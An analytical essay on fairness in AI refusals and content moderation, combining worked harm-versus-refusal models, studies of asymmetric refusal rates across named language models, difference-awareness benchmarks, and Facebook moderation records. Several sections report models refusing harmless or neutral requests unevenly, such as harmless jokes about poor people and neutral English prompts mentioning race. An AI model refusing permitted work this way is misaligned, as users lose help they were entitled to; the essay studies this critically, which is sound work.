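If only harm counts, the best rate is always zero. But refusing a request also costs the user something. Suppose this cost ranges evenly from 5 units, for a comedian from the second group with a show tonight, down to 0, for somebody who was bored. Suppose also that the model can tell these users apart. If you simply add up gains and losses, the model should write a joke whenever refusing would cost more than the joke would harm. When the highest cost is *B* and each joke does *w* units of harm, the best rate is

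*p* = 1 − *w*/*B*

or zero if *w* is larger than *B*. That gives 80% for the first group and 40% for the second, so the harms are 800 and 1,200. Neither the rates nor the harms are equal.

The answer depends heavily on what the jokes are worth to users:

| Highest cost of a refusal | Best rates | Harm to each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% and 0% | 500 and 0 |
| 5 | 80% and 40% | 800 and 1,200 |
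| 10 | 90% and 70% | 900 and 2,100 |

Equalising harm can therefore do more damage than it prevents. Suppose users lose up to 5 units of value when the model refuses a joke, and the model writes only the 100 most valuable jokes about the second group. Cutting these to 33 would spare the group 200 units of harm, but users would lose about 311 units from the 67 refusals.

Under Parfit's Priority View, the second group's losses matter more if that group is worse off. If those losses are weighted by 1.5, each joke about the group counts as 4.5 units, and the best rate falls from 40% to 10%.

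If a model can't tell the comedian from the bored user, it has to use the average of 2.5 units for both. It should then write every joke about the first group and none about the second, which leaves the comedian worse off than if the model could tell the two users apart.

Wilms and Heitz proved something similar for decisions based on predictions, such as loans. The best compromises between the decision-maker's goals and fairness to groups use a separate cut-off for each group. In the example, the cut-offs are 1 unit and 3 units. They also found that with some metrics, the best compromise is to choose people who are less likely to succeed over those who are more likely to. A model trained to equalise harm could go wrong similarly, by writing the cruellest jokes it can about the first group.

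### Minimum standards

The model could also equalise the harm by fulfilling 30% of the requests about the first group, so that each group suffers 300 units. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the usual methods often level down like this, although nobody intends it.

One of their examples is a cancer screening tool that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white ones. The developer makes it flag possible cancer more readily in Black patients, until any further improvement would reduce accuracy too much. A gap remains, and the only way left to close it is to miss more cancers in white patients.

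Software can make groups more equal by treating one of them worse, and this can go unnoticed. Demographic parity requires only that groups receive positive decisions at the same rate, whether that rate is zero, 100% or anything in between. Developers usually want the most accurate system that satisfies the metric, and they lose the least accuracy by changing the least certain decisions in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example for Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, and found that it reached demographic parity partly by giving men fewer positive decisions. Fairness reports often give only the gap between groups, which would hide this reduction.

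They propose setting a minimum for every group instead, such as a share of cancers that the tool must find. Making one group worse off never helps to meet a minimum. On the same data, they raised the rate of positive decisions for women to match the rate for men, without lowering the men's rate. But a system built this way will typically be less accurate than an ordinary one with the same gap between groups.

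For jokes, the equivalent is a maximum amount of harm. Suppose a developer allows at most 150 units per 1,000 requests about any group:

| Policy | Rates | Harm | Equal rates? | Equal harm? | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for both | 10% and 10% | 100 and 300 | Yes | No | No |
| Fewer jokes about the second group | 10% and 3.3% | 100 and 100 | No | Yes | Yes |
| More jokes about the first group | 30% and 10% | 300 and 300 | No | Yes | No |
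| Just enough to meet the limit | 10% and 5% | 100 and 150 | No | No | Yes |
| Refuse everything | 0% and 0% | 0 and 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The limit rules out levelling down but still allows the model to refuse everything. To prevent that, the developer needs a second standard, such as fulfilling at least 90% of the acceptable requests about each group. The two standards can conflict. If 100 of the requests about the second group are acceptable, the model has to write at least 90 jokes, which do 270 units of harm at 3 units each. The developer could then relax one of the standards or have the model write gentler jokes. At 1.5 units each, 90 jokes would do 135 units of harm.

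A group average can also hide severe harm to one member. A total of 150 units of harm might mean that 50 people were mildly annoyed or that one person lost her job. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, point out that most theories of justice are about individuals, and they suggest using group metrics to check who bears the failures when a system falls short of its ideal. For a chatbot, that would mean setting a limit on harm to any one person, then checking whether harm exceeds it more often for members of one group than for members of another.

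### Who sets the weights

All of this depends on the figure of 3 units, which is invented. Real figures are easiest to find for financial harm. Ramnarayan suggests weighting wrongly refused loans by how much the refusal hurts the applicant, which is more for a poor applicant than a rich one, and economists have studied how much more. But if the harm depends on many features of a person, the data needed grows roughly exponentially with the number of features. For jokes, the relevant features might include the target's job, savings, fame and group, and nobody has data like that.

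The experiments that Emmer and colleagues combined suggest a ratio of about 2 between marginalised and other groups, but don't rule out 1. In the example where refusals do up to 5 units of harm, the best rate is 80% if the second group has a weight of 1, and zero if it has a weight of 5.

In practice, researchers mostly choose the weights themselves. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) scored the fairness of eight language models, giving a weight of 3 to uses such as medicine and hiring, 2 to uses such as education, and 1 to general chatbots and news summaries. They acknowledge that this weighting is subjective. They gave chatbots a low weight because users can usually check other sources and understand the system's limits, but that doesn't help a person whom the chatbot describes to a user, such as a shop assistant.

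The paper reports that GPT-4.1 fell from second place to fourth after the scores were weighted. But GPT-4.1 ranks fifth on both the plain and the weighted average of its twelve published scores, so the weights don't seem to explain the fall.

Other researchers use AI models to judge harm. *SHARP* (2026) has three models rate how harmful each response is, and warns that the results depend on which judges are chosen. The scoring guide in *Safe for Whom?* (2025) separates how severe a harm would be from how likely it is for a particular user, given their vulnerabilities. The same distinction would be useful for targets, but a chatbot usually knows even less about them than about the user.

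Baumann and colleagues cite earlier work showing that enforcing fairness with the wrong weights can hurt marginalised groups. For example, if a developer overestimates how much jokes hurt a group, the model will needlessly refuse requests from that group's own comedians. The people who might set the weights also have a stake in them, since low weights save developers trouble and a group's advocates may have reason to ask for high ones.

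In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that how strongly to correct for unfairness is a question about values that needs political debate. He would use metrics only to diagnose problems, never as targets for a system to meet. Metrics can also miss unfairness in who has to take a test. Employers use automated personality tests mostly on applicants for low-paid work, such as retail and call centres, and rarely on the engineers who build the tests. A test could treat every race equally and still burden mainly poorer people, and no metric calculated only from the test's results would reveal this.

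A developer could make the weights less contentious by attaching them to consequences instead of groups. Losing a job would count the same whoever lost it, and the developer would then have to estimate how likely a given post is to make someone lose their job. That is still hard, but it is a factual question, and people who disagree about which groups matter most might agree on the answer.

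## What language models do when the target's identity is changed

A developer can find out how a model already treats different targets without first agreeing on any weights. Several research teams have run the usual method, the swap test, on jokes, hostile posts and decisions about people. Most of the models they tested responded differently to different targets. The teams disagree about whether that is a fault, and some mark as a mistake roughly what others mark as correct.

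### Jokes with the speaker and target reversed

Kim and colleagues wrote 80 requests for jokes, with blanks for a speaker and a target. Half asked openly for something nasty, such as a one-liner mocking the target's appearance, and half for something harmless, such as a lighthearted joke about the target's hairstyle. The researchers filled the blanks with 33 identities, from "Hindu" to "janitor", and sent the requests to five models from 2024 and 2025.

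They then compared each request with its reverse. If RR(A→B) is the percentage of requests that a model refuses when A jokes about B, the asymmetric refusal rate is

ARR = |RR(A→B) − RR(B→A)|

The table gives this gap in percentage points for some of the pairs. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Joke that models refused more often than its reverse | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
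|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy person about a poor one | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 (n.s.) |
| Able-bodied person about a physically disabled one | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| White person about a Black one | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Skinny person about a fat one | 27.5 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 (n.s.) |
| Software engineer about a janitor | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 (n.s.) |
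| Atheist about a Jewish person | 31.3 | 15.0 (n.s.) | 25.0 | 8.8 (n.s.) | 3.8 (n.s.) |

These pairs have the largest gaps in their categories, so they overstate the typical gap. Even so, four of the models behaved roughly as if they followed the comedians' rule against punching down. Grok 4 mostly didn't, except on race. The researchers had included it because its developer trained it with fewer restrictions.

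How a model refused could also depend on who was joking about whom. When GPT-4o refused a white person's joke about a Black person, 63% of its refusals were flat. When it refused a Black person's joke about a white person, 25% were, and it often offered a substitute joke instead.

Protecting poor people from insults can't fully explain the first row. The gap of 67.5 points means that Claude refused 54 more of the 80 jokes when they were about the poor than when they were about the wealthy. Only 40 of the 80 were nasty, so even if Claude refused every nasty joke about the poor and wrote every nasty joke about the wealthy, it must also have refused at least 14 more harmless jokes about the poor than about the wealthy.

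GPT-4o also judged whether each reply, including its own, counted as a refusal. This could have biased the results, but a human annotator agreed with it on 97% of a sample of 1,540, and a different AI judge found the same direction of asymmetry in 42 of 44 pairs.

### Changing only the target

These gaps mix the effects of speaker and target, so to isolate the target's power you need the requests that named no speaker. Kim and colleagues report how much naming a speaker changed the refusal rate, which they call the speaker effect:

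SE(A→B) = RR(A→B) − RR(B)

Here RR(B) is the refusal rate for jokes about B with no speaker. For the fat and skinny pair they give this effect in both directions, so you can work backwards to the gap between the two targets:

RR(fat) − RR(skinny) = ARR − SE(skinny→fat) + SE(fat→skinny)

The gap is 52.5 points for GPT-4o (43.75 + 10 − 1.25), 33.75 for both Claude and DeepSeek, 38.75 for Gemini and 2.5 for Grok. Apart from Grok, the models were much more likely to write jokes about skinny people than about fat people, even when nobody in particular was telling the jokes.

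For poor and wealthy people, naming the speaker had no statistically significant effect in either direction for any model. With only 80 requests in each comparison, an effect of about 15 points could have gone undetected. Even if two such effects had both widened Claude's 67.5-point gap, the target alone would still account for 37.5 points, so most of the gap seems to come from who the joke is about.

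The speaker's identity mattered most when people joked about their own group. GPT-4o's refusal rate for jokes about fat people was 45 percentage points lower when the speaker was fat, and its rate for jokes about white people was 34 points lower when the speaker was white. Human audiences are also more forgiving when people joke about their own group.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test without naming a speaker. They put 41 groups into 800 hostile requests, such as one for a blog post arguing that the group doesn't deserve good schools and hospitals. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro (with its safety filter on and off). On average, the models refused most often when the request targeted transgender people, Mexicans, Jews or Muslims, and least often when it targeted men, women, Americans, Canadians,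 French people or Taoists. Only GPT-4o's differences between genders could easily have been due to chance.

Khorramrouz and Levy call this pattern bias, which seems right here whatever you think about power. Every request was hostile, so a model could close the gap by also refusing the requests about French people, without reducing any group's protection. In the harmless half of the joke requests, closing the gap would instead mean writing more jokes about poor people.

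The models rarely refused requests that targeted some identities, such as being American, and often refused requests that targeted others, such as being transgender. When a target combined one of each kind, the models tended to refuse about as often as they did for the often refused identity alone. They don't seem to average the two rates.

### Power or familiar words

Some of these results are hard to explain by social power. Women and Taoists were among the groups for which models refused hostile requests least often, even though Taoists have little power in the countries where developers train most of these models. A simpler explanation is that models learn caution from examples of hateful text and refuse requests that resemble them. Text attacking Jews and Muslims is much more common than text attacking Taoists. This is a guess, since neither team examined the training data.

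*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the guess. It gave models neutral prompts about various groups, in English and in Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts, most often because of race, and none of the Swahili ones. It refused 17.8% of the English prompts that mentioned a "Black person". If GPT-5.2 had been weighing how vulnerable a group is, it would probably have refused some of the Swahili prompts too. A Gemini model in the same study refused nothing in either language, which was the right response to neutral prompts.

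So a model can appear to follow a rule about power while following a rule about wording. The two rules will often give the same result, because people have written a lot of abuse about groups with little power. They give different results for a shop assistant, whose job gives her little protection but whose job title probably doesn't appear in much hate speech.

### Questions that reward telling groups apart

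The tests so far treat a changed response as a warning sign. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 of them rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups. It argues that this is a mistake because some differences matter, and it introduces 16,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether models can recognise the ones that do.

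The questions come in eight sets of 2,000. Four sets are about facts, such as which religious groups could seek asylum from a given country, and four depend on values, such as which of two phrases is more harmful. For half the questions in each set, the correct answer names one of two groups, and for the rest it is that the groups should be treated alike.

The study gives each model two scores. In the half where the difference matters, let *A* be the number of times the model picks the right group, *B* the number of times it picks the wrong one, and *C* the number of times it says there is no difference. In the other half, let *D* and *E* be the number of times it wrongly picks the first or the second group. Then

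DiffAware = *A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

CtxtAware = *A* / (*A* + *D* + *E*)

DiffAware, short for difference awareness, measures how often the model identifies a difference that matters. CtxtAware, short for contextual awareness, measures how often the distinctions the model draws are warranted.

Suppose that on 1,000 questions where the groups differ, a model picks the right group 600 times, picks the wrong group 100 times, and answers that there is no difference 300 times. On another 1,000 questions where the groups don't differ, it wrongly picks a group 200 times. Its DiffAware score is 600/1,000 = 0.6, and its CtxtAware score is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. A model that always answered "no difference" would score 0 on DiffAware. A model that always picked a group, and picked the right one whenever the groups differed, would score 1 on DiffAware but only 1,000/2,000 = 0.5 on CtxtAware. Guessing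 gives about a third on both.

Among the ten models in the study, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B did best on two popular older fairness tests, with scores between 0.95 and 1. On the new questions they rarely scored above 0.75. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware, which suggests the problem won't disappear as models improve unless developers train for it.

Telling a model to be unbiased usually made things worse. The researchers tried four such instructions on three of the larger models, and DiffAware fell in nearly every case, most sharply on the questions about values. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation said after the instruction that neither sex was. The opposite instruction, to pay attention to differences between groups, raised DiffAware on the value questions but generally lowered CtxtAware, meaning that the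 models distinguished between groups more readily but were no better at judging when they should.

### When one test's bias is another test's right answer

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* includes a question about which is more harmful, a joke that Africans take out loans to buy food or the same joke about Europeans. A model that answers "equally harmful" loses a point. But if a user asked a model to write both jokes and it wrote only the one about Europeans, Kim and colleagues would count the difference as bias.

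Neither answer key is neutral:

| Test | What scores well | The value judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes (Kim and colleagues) | The same refusal rate in both directions | Who is joking about whom shouldn't decide whether a model writes the joke |
| Hostile requests (Khorramrouz and Levy) | The same refusal rate for every group | Every group deserves the same protection from deliberate attacks |
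| Harmful assumptions (*Fairness through Difference Awareness*) | Choosing the assumption that fits a stereotype | Assumptions that fit a stereotype do more harm than ones that don't |
| Offensive phrases (same study) | Choosing the phrase about the marginalised group | An insult is worse if it reinforces a stereotype about a marginalised group |
| Access to well-paid jobs (same study) | Favouring extra effort for an underrepresented minority | Affirmative action is needed to correct past discrimination |
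| Cultural borrowing (same study) | Saying who should avoid wearing a Lakota war bonnet at a costume contest | It is harmful to exploit another culture in ways that deprive its members of material benefits |

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* states the value behind each set and lets people choose the sets they consider relevant. It notes that someone who rejects affirmative action can still use the set on it to learn about a model. It cites Matsuda, among others, for the harmful assumptions, so a model that rates racial insults as equally bad whoever they target loses points partly because its answer conflicts with her view.

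The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one tests what a model writes and the other tests what it rates as worse. A model could rate the joke about Africans as worse, decline to write either joke, and get full marks on both tests.

They conflict only if the model acts on its ranking. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* defends the ranking partly because websites decide how urgently a person should look at a post, as well as whether to delete it. That is a good reason for a website with 10,000 reported posts and 50 moderators, but a weaker one for a chatbot, which doesn't need moderators to refuse both jokes.

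Kim and colleagues want models to apply one standard when refusing malicious jokes, so that a model refuses a gay person's attack on straight people as well as the reverse. But they also want models to consider context. When a model interprets a joke that somebody has already told, they say the right behaviour is "not identical treatment", because the same words can mean different things between different people. They cite the work on difference awareness with approval.

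They complain that models are too confident. In another experiment, models read a joke and judged the speaker's intentions. The models judged the intent malicious 73% of the time when a white person told a Black person a joke about Chinese people, and 44% of the time when a Black person told a white person the same jokes. They could have answered "uncertain" but hardly ever did. This criticism seems fair, since the speaker's race is very weak evidence of the intention behind a joke about a third group. But the bias score used in the experiment counts any gap between the two directions, so it would also penalise a model for a difference that the context justified.

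The set of offensive phrases has a different weakness because it contains no pair of equally bad insults. For half of the set, the researchers took insults aimed at marginalised groups and had an AI model replace each group with a dominant one. In the other half, where the correct answer is that the phrases don't differ, both phrases are harmless, such as descriptions of an actress and a singer. A model could therefore get full marks by always choosing the insult about the marginalised group, and the test wouldn't show whether it ever recognises that two insults are equally bad.

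We can't tell which answer key is closer to the truth without measuring how the jokes affect people, and none of these studies measures harm to an actual target. Kim and colleagues come nearest, but they had models play the person hearing the joke. GPT-4o's replies were much less welcoming when the joke came from someone with a privileged background (2.5 out of 5) than when the roles were reversed (4.1). These replies only predict how people would react, and they may simply repeat the stereotype the study was testing for.

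Responses from real people in the photo-search experiments partly support the answer key for harmful assumptions. Women minded errors that fitted a stereotype more than errors that violated one, but men minded the violations more, so by the answer key those men are wrong about what harms them.

### Whether equal treatment is a shortcut

Zhang and colleagues attribute low DiffAware scores to the equal-treatment shortcut, which lets a model avoid working out whether a difference is relevant and what follows from it. They favour this explanation over the possibility that models don't know which differences matter.

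They tested this on ten models, using the four sets of questions about values. In the first step, the model is given two principles from Rawls, one about equal liberty and one about helping the least advantaged, and decides whether group membership matters by answering "liberty" or "difference". In the second step, it answers the original question. To check whether the first step affected the final answers, they also replaced the model's label with the correct one or a deliberately wrong one. The table gives DiffAware as a percentage, averaged over the ten models.

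| Questions | Direct answer | Two steps, model's own label | Two steps, correct label | Two steps, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 33 | 52 | 53 | 50 |
| Offensive phrases | 24 | 53 | 53 | 49 |
| Access to well-paid jobs | 57 | 85 | 86 | 52 |
| Cultural borrowing | 43 | 54 | 57 | 37 |

The improvement over a direct answer is large. On jobs and cultural borrowing, the wrong label removes it, as you would expect if the first step guides the second. But on the two sets about insults and stereotypes, the models did almost as well after being told that group membership was irrelevant, so reaching the right conclusion in the first step wasn't what helped them there. Perhaps just raising the subject of group membership was enough.

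The method also makes models label questions "difference" when the groups should be treated alike. Nine of the ten models split their labels more unevenly than 80 to 20 on average, although the correct split was 50 to 50. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, labelled 97% of the questions about jobs "difference". Its DiffAware score on that set rose from 77% to 90%, but its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. These figures imply that it treated the groups alike in only about 14% of the cases where it should have, down from 44%.

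Zhang and colleagues also gave seven smaller models the same question with either the "difference" or the "liberty" label and recorded which neurons, the small computing units in the network, changed their activity most. They then switched off the 100 most affected neurons in each layer and asked the questions about jobs again. Switching off the "difference" neurons lowered the models' score by about 14 percentage points on questions where the groups differ, and switching off the "liberty" neurons lowered it by about 20 points on questions where the groups should be treated alike. Switching off random neurons had little effect.

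When the models answered without any label, the "liberty" neurons were the more active group in over 70% of questions for six of the seven models. The "liberty" group also had about 11% fewer neurons. The researchers take this as evidence that equal treatment is the easier default. It is good evidence of a default, but it doesn't explain the cause. The models may treat groups equally because developers trained them to, not because it is easier.

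GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 are among the newest models in these studies, although developers have since released newer ones. GPT-5.6 Luna had the same weakness as the models from 2024. It picked the more harmful assumption 17% of the time when it answered directly, and 0% of the time when the researchers asked it to make sure its answer was unbiased.

A developer who adds "be unbiased" to a model's instructions may therefore be choosing formal equality without realising it. That could be reasonable for deciding which jokes to write, but it would be a bad choice for questions about employment law or asylum, where treating the groups alike gives a false answer.

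### Choosing between two people

A model that has to choose one of two candidates for a promotion can't treat them the same way, as it could by refusing two jokes. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, tested 20 models on choices of this kind. In 12 scenarios the chosen person got something good, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and in 12 others something bad, such as a layoff or an eviction. Each model saw every pair of files twice, with the man's and woman's names and stated genders swapped the second time, so the quality of the files couldn't explain a preference for either gender.

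The models chose the woman in 56.4% of the good scenarios. That fell to 54.1% when Rozado removed the line stating each person's gender but left the names. In the bad scenarios, the models chose the man only 51.3% of the time. Differences between ethnic groups were tiny in the good scenarios, and no model showed a significant difference in the bad ones.

These gaps are far smaller than the ones for jokes. The studies used different sets of models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models don't apply one general policy of favouring people with less power. If they did, you would expect them to clearly prefer Black candidates over white ones, and to protect women from layoffs as much as they favour them for promotions.

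The order of the files mattered at least as much as gender. In the good scenarios, models chose whichever person came first 57.2% of the time. A developer can reduce this effect by running each comparison in both orders, which is much easier than removing a preference between groups. Rozado also cites an earlier study of job applications in which models treated men and women more equally when they assessed each person separately.

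AI models wrote all the files in the experiment, so the files may lack the subtle differences found in real applications. But the design is sound, and Rozado published every decision, so readers who distrust the publisher can check the results.

Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, found much larger differences when they asked GPT-4, now an old model, about violence. GPT-4 rated whether it would be acceptable to harm one person to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). It rated harassing a woman 1 every time, while its ratings for harassing a man averaged 3.3. Abusing a woman also got a 1, compared with an average of 4.2 for a man. But for torture, the averages were 4.3 for a woman and 4.7 for a man, a difference that could easily be chance.

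GPT-4 therefore rated torturing a woman as more acceptable than harassing her, which no sensible view about women's vulnerability implies. Fulgu and Capraro suggest that human trainers had taught the model to be especially careful about mistreatment that comes up in debates about gender equality, such as harassment and abuse. They didn't compare GPT-4 with a version without this training, so the cause is uncertain, but the explanation fits the evidence from Swahili that models can react to particular words.

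They also asked GPT-4 to rank the same acts by how wrong they were. This time it ranked torture as worse than abuse and abuse as worse than harassment, and did not distinguish between men and women. Someone who had only asked GPT-4 for its principles would have concluded that it treated the sexes equally. To find out what rule a model follows, a developer has to give it the actual requests, in several wordings and preferably in several languages.

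## What content moderation records show about uniform rules

Social media companies applied uniform speech rules to billions of people long before anyone wrote a behaviour specification for a chatbot. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Facebook's rulebook in 2008 was a single page, ending with an instruction to moderators to take down anything else that made them uncomfortable. By 2013 it ran to 15,000 words, and the company wanted one set of rules to work in every country. Leaked documents, audits and enforcement statistics provide the longest record so far of how symmetric policies work in practice.

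Moderators can fail the target of an attack by leaving it up, or a speaker by deleting a harmless post. A company can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The records show that the same group can suffer from both.

### White men and black children

Angwin and Grassegger (2017), in *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech*, described a training slide on which moderators had to say whether Facebook protected female drivers, black children or white men, and the correct answer was white men.

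Facebook protected a group only if every trait that defined it was on a list that included race, sex, religion, national origin, sexual orientation and serious disability. White men were protected because race and sex were both on the list. Black children counted as an unprotected subset of Black people because age was not listed, so users could attack them much more freely. Facebook had left subsets unprotected because some of them, such as female drivers, didn't seem especially sensitive, and because its default was to allow speech.

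The rule would have passed a swap test that changed only race, because it protected black men and left white children unprotected. The slide makes the rule look biased towards white people because the groups it compares differ in age as well as race.

The rule still had strange results. Clay Higgins, a US congressman, wrote a post calling for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims, and Facebook left it up because it targeted only a subset of Muslims. Didi Delgado, a poet and Black Lives Matter activist, wrote that all white people are racist, and Facebook deleted her post and disabled her account for seven days. Delgado could have avoided this by writing about "racist white people", who are also a subset, but a rule that allows a call to kill people and forbids a generalisation about them has the wrong priorities. Moderators checked whether the group was fully protected before they considered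 how bad the attack was.

Danielle Citron, a law professor, told ProPublica that such colour-blindness would protect "the people who least need it". Monika Bickert, who ran Facebook's policy team, replied that people in a global community disagree about what they should be allowed to share, so no policy always gives perfect outcomes. In a follow-up, ProPublica reported that Facebook had added age to the list but kept the rule about subsets.

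Even this rule didn't stay uniform. When large numbers of Syrian refugees arrived in Europe, Facebook gave migrants partial protection. Users could call them "filthy" but couldn't call them "filth".

### Facebook's 2020 change

In mid-2019 Facebook began letting software delete hate speech before a person had seen it. The written rule treated insults against all races the same, but the software was much better at finding some insults than others.

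Roughly 90% of the hate speech Facebook took down expressed contempt or disgust for white people and men, or called them inferior, according to an internal document from April 2020 that The Washington Post reported on in November 2021. During the June 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd, the three derogatory terms the software removed most were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker", according to *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020).

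Facebook's users had different priorities. Its researchers had asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 real examples of hate speech. Of the ten examples rated worst, five targeted Black people, two targeted LGBTQ people, and the others targeted women, Mexicans and white people. The researchers expected executives to worry about conservatives, so they also interviewed white conservatives in Southern states, who broadly agreed with the ratings.

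The researchers found three reasons for the mismatch. Facebook's rules didn't distinguish between targets, so contempt for white people counted the same as contempt for Black people. The software concentrated on common, mild insults such as "men are pigs" and missed rarer, nastier ones. Facebook had also stopped automatically deleting many slurs, because the software couldn't detect when members of a group were using a slur affectionately among themselves. This kept Black and gay users from having such posts deleted, but slurs attacking Black and gay people also stayed up.

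In October 2020 Facebook changed its software so that it no longer automatically deleted contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. According to the documents, this reduced deletions by about 10,000 a day. Such comments still broke the rules, and users could still report them. Because the written policy stayed symmetric, someone who read only the policy would not have known that enforcement had become asymmetric.

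The 10,000 figure casts some doubt on the 90% figure. Facebook said it had acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2020, or about 240,000 a day. If nine-tenths of those had been insults to white people and men, the change should have cut deletions by much more than 10,000 a day, or about 4%. The 90% figure probably describes an earlier period or a narrower set of deletions. The Washington Post noted that the figure's time frame was unclear.

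Facebook's researchers had wanted to go much further. They proposed that the software should automatically delete hate speech only when it targeted Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people or people of mixed race, though it would still delete direct threats against anyone. Joel Kaplan, the head of public policy, and other executives rejected this in February 2020 because they thought the list left out too many groups, including women and Mexicans. A document prepared for Kaplan also warned that some "conservative partners" might resist.

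Whatever the executives' motives, the first objection seems right. Users in Facebook's own survey had put a post about women and a post about Mexicans among the ten worst. Facebook could have made better use of the survey by ranking the attacks by severity. It partly did this by scoring types of attack, so that "Gay people are disgusting" had a higher priority than "Men are pigs".

### One threshold, unequal mistakes

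Moderation software typically gives each post a score, and the company acts on posts that score above a threshold. Using one threshold for everyone can be unfair because some people's harmless posts get higher scores than others'.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on each of two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers. The first misclassified 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For the second, the rates of tweets misclassified as abusive were 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively.

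Oddly, the first classifier was more accurate overall on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%). It made mistakes on only 5.7% of those tweets but on 46.3% of the inoffensive ones, so the inoffensive ones can't have been more than about 12% of the total. The crowd workers must have labelled the other 88% or so as offensive. A company that checked only overall accuracy would have concluded that its software served Black users better.

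Those labels may be unreliable too. In a separate experiment, crowd workers said that 42.5% of a sample of tweets in African American English could offend someone, while workers who were told the dialect said so of 33.1%. If some of the "offensive" labels were mistakes, the classifiers wrongly flagged even more tweets than were counted as errors. The classifiers were research models, however, and Sap and colleagues guessed each tweet's dialect from its words.

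Commercial systems have similar problems. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five services that websites use to screen comments. The table shows the services' error rates on two of the four test sets. The first contains hints and stereotypes, partly written by AI, and the second contains short, explicit posts.

| Service | Subtle: harmless posts flagged | Subtle: hateful posts missed | Explicit: harmless posts flagged | Explicit: hateful posts missed |
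|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

The services relied heavily on words that name groups. Half of a set of 400 statements about Jews were harmless, but Google's service flagged 385 of them. In swap tests with neutral words, "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while words for Latinos often scored lower than "white". The services missed a lot of hate speech that didn't name a group, especially hate speech about LGBTQ and disabled people.

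Gay people are therefore harmed both when their own posts are deleted and when attacks on them stay up. Lowering the threshold for deletion would catch more attacks but delete more of their own posts, and raising it would do the reverse. They need software that distinguishes the two more accurately. Hartmann and colleagues ran these tests in 2024, and newer language models may well do better.

### Who says their posts disappeared

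Surveys can collect data that platforms don't publish. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 Americans whether a site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Among transgender participants, 46% had lost content, compared with 26% of cisgender participants. Among conservatives, 34% had lost content, compared with 25% of moderates. Black participants didn't clearly lose content more often than white participants, but a larger share had lost an account (16% compared with 10%).

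These rates don't tell us which removals were mistakes, so the researchers asked 207 people from the three groups what had happened:

| What the site removed | Conservative | Transgender | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false information | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| Posts treated as adult that followed the site's rules | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| Posts about racism or racial justice | 1% | 6% | 11% |

Haimson and colleagues conclude that sites mostly removed conservatives' posts for breaking the rules, but often removed transgender and Black people's posts by mistake or in unclear cases. If so, equalising removal rates would be a bad remedy, because sites would have to either leave up false medical advice or delete more posts that broke no rules.

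The evidence for this is fairly weak. The researchers couldn't see the posts, so they relied on what people told them. They also had to decide what counted as false or as hate speech, and they acknowledge that all of them are liberal. But the pattern for Black users fits other evidence. Lace Watkins, who ran an anti-racism page on Facebook, told Dwoskin and colleagues that she wrote "wipipo" because the software often deleted posts containing the word "white".

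### Whose standard the rule enforces

A uniform rule against "toxic" posts still needs someone to decide what is toxic. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) uses 16,221 Americans' judgments of 102,463 comments. Shown the same comments, women wanted to remove 33% and men 30%. Asian participants wanted to remove 39%, the most of any racial group.

Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators. For each comment, one team member who had rated it decided whether it stayed up. They measured how much this moderation reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

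Making the moderation team representative of the population didn't equalise protection. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users got less protection than other users until lesbian, gay and bisexual moderators made up about 40% of the team. Black users got the least protection of any racial group, both when the team was representative and when its makeup matched that of actual moderators.

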